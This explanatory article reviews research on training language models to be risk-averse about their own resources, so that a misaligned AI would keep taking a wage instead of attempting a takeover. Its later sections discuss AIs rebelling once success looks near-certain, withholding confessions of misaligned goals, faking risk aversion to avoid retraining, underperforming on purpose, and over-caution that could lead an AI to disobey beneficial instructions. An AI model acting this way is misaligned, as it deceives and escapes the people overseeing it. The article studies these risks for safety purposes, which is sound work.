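Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but its risk aversion matters when it could seize enormous resources. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tests whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. In its benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, the model imagines that it has its own bank account and chooses between gambles. The "cooperate" option is best for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.01, while the "rebel" option has a higher expected value but is riskier.

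They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then tested it on astronomical ones:

| Training method | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some exactly tied options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which shifts the network's internal activations | 39% |

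Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. The preference carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, much further than memorising dollar amounts would allow. But even the best versions chose the risky option about 30% of the time, which the researchers say is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

### Training a character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition toward risk aversion, because a model fine-tuned on gambles might learn only how to answer questions in that format. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula and α = 0.01. They made twelve versions that varied in phrasing and number of worked examples.

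For each version, a student model answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt. Training moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student behaved more as though it also had the constitution in its prompt. The 960 training questions covered subjects from personal finance to grant-making, but none used the benchmark's usual format, a choice between two options with numerical probabilities.

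Dhoot and colleagues used two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion. They compared the students with models trained on the benchmark's own low-stakes questions using fine-tuning, fine-tuning with ties, or DPO. The students were competitive on the benchmark's main tests even though they had never been trained on its format.

The researchers then changed the format. They placed the decision inside a larger piece of work, required a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words like "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget freely. They also tested gambles close to the point of indifference. Averaged over the four families of changed tests that measured risk aversion, the best students did as follows:

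| Model family | Best character-trained students | Models trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| Gemma | matched or beaten by the benchmark-trained models | equal or better |

When given no menu of options, the benchmark-trained models often answered in their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble, which suggests that they had partly learned a format. Character training avoided this on Qwen, but the figures are for the best of twelve constitutions, so a developer who tries only one should expect weaker results. On the original format, Gemma students came close to their teachers, while Qwen students improved much less. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every gamble near the point of indifference and answered without calculating.

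Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…") on all four models. Adding worked examples usually reduced cooperation.

### A stronger preference for immediate reward

Character training also changed some answers unrelated to risk. On a set of questions about AI behaviour, all four models became more likely to give answers that favoured immediate reward, which Dhoot and colleagues call the largest consistent side effect. Stated interest in wealth stayed close to its original level, answers about power-seeking changed modestly, and general knowledge scores changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

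The questions measure stated preferences, so they don't show that the models had become myopic in their reasoning. If the preference is real, it could help the proposal by giving an AI less reason to wait years for a chance to take over, but it could also hurt the proposal by making the AI value deferred payments less. Thornley and MacAskill want to use deferred payments for work that people can't yet evaluate, such as alignment research. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment in five years has to be about $630 to match $394 today. At 50% a year, it has to be about $3,000. Dhoot and colleagues advise against using risk-aversion training as a safety layer until researchers understand such side effects.

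### Waiting for better odds

A risk-averse AI may collect its wage until a takeover is almost certain to succeed. An AI that is sure of receiving payments worth $800 rebels only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99.97%. But if it thinks it has only a 90% chance of being paid, it rebels once its chance of success exceeds about 90%.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method fails for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of success. They expect weaker systems to come first, including the same system earlier in training. A weaker system would have to consider that an apparent opportunity might be a test or that monitors might catch it. During this period, developers could pay AIs to reveal their misalignment and to work on aligning later systems.

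Some critics prefer risk-neutral AIs because such AIs might attempt a takeover early, when it is unlikely to succeed, and a failed attempt would be more convincing evidence than a confession made for money. Defenders of the proposal reply that even a small chance of a successful takeover is a serious risk to take for the sake of evidence, and that a failed attempt may look ambiguous.

### Caution about the deal itself

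An AI trained to avoid risk may also refuse deals it sees as risky. Suppose an AI has a wage worth $394, and its developers offer a bonus for admitting to misaligned goals. The AI fears that if it confesses, they will stop the wage and not pay the bonus. Under the CARA formula with α = 0.01, it refuses to confess, however large the bonus, if it puts the chance of ending up with nothing above about 2%. If it were sure to get the bonus, anything above $394 would be enough. With a wage ten times as large, practically any doubt would keep it silent. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, which makes rebellion less attractive but also gives the AI more to lose by confessing.

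Developers would therefore need to guarantee that a confession never leaves the AI with nothing, and the AI would have to believe them. Earning that trust is difficult because developers control almost everything the AI sees and often test it with invented scenarios. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs from the start, making public commitments, setting up legally binding trusts and reserving some communication channels for genuine offers. Keeping payments small makes the offers more credible, since the AI can see that its developers can easily afford them.

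### Effects on useful work

Developers want many AI systems to take sensible risks, but ordinary safety training may already discourage this. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion. They warn that this training can reduce valuable risk-taking.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that they want the AI to be cautious only with its own resources. Hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own money, but their employers design bonuses that make them closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. Paying a misaligned AI could even make it more useful by giving it a reason not to underperform on purpose. Suppose doing a task properly would reduce the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return,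 while a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

It may be hard to train an AI to be cautious with its own money without also making it more cautious with other people's. Under the constitution, the model should follow users' own risk preferences, but Dhoot and colleagues found that some of its caution carried over to decisions about a user's money.

A more basic problem is that CARA utility has no lower limit. At α = 0.01, an agent refuses any gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,400, however much it could win. If the agent is similarly risk-averse about human welfare, it might disobey a beneficial instruction that very slightly raises the risk of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill say that in an extreme case it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. They therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and think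 CARA fits better with goals such as following instructions within fixed limits.

### Hypothetical money and real conduct

The experiments tested models' stated choices in an imaginary scenario, which may not predict what an agent does with real resources. Thornley and MacAskill propose training with real payments that the AI can spend, subject to safety checks. Developers could offer it small lotteries, train it to choose as a CARA agent would, and pay out the prizes.

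They could also add payments to ordinary RL. The payment for each reward is set so that the AI's CARA utility rises by a fixed multiple β of the reward. For a task with a single reward $r$ and no earlier payments, the rule is

$$P = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1 - \beta r).$$

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, a reward of 0.5 comes with $29 and a reward of 1 with $69. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a certain reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0. It therefore treats a sure $29 as equal to a gamble that averages $35, as though it were risk-averse about money. The method has no effect on risk attitudes if the return can take only two values, because the best policy is then to maximise the chance of the higher one. For such tasks, Thornley and MacAskill suggest adding bets on the AI's own success.

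However, an AI that cares only about reward and ignores the money would behave the same way during training. An AI that already has ambitious goals might also fake risk aversion to avoid being changed. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil the preference before an AI can fake it, because the preference is simple and seems quick to learn. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples.

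One proposal is to train agents on prizes below $1,000 and test them on prizes up to $100,000, which would show whether they remain risk-averse when a hundred times more real money is at stake. Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they would still have to infer how it would act in that situation from its choices at much lower stakes.
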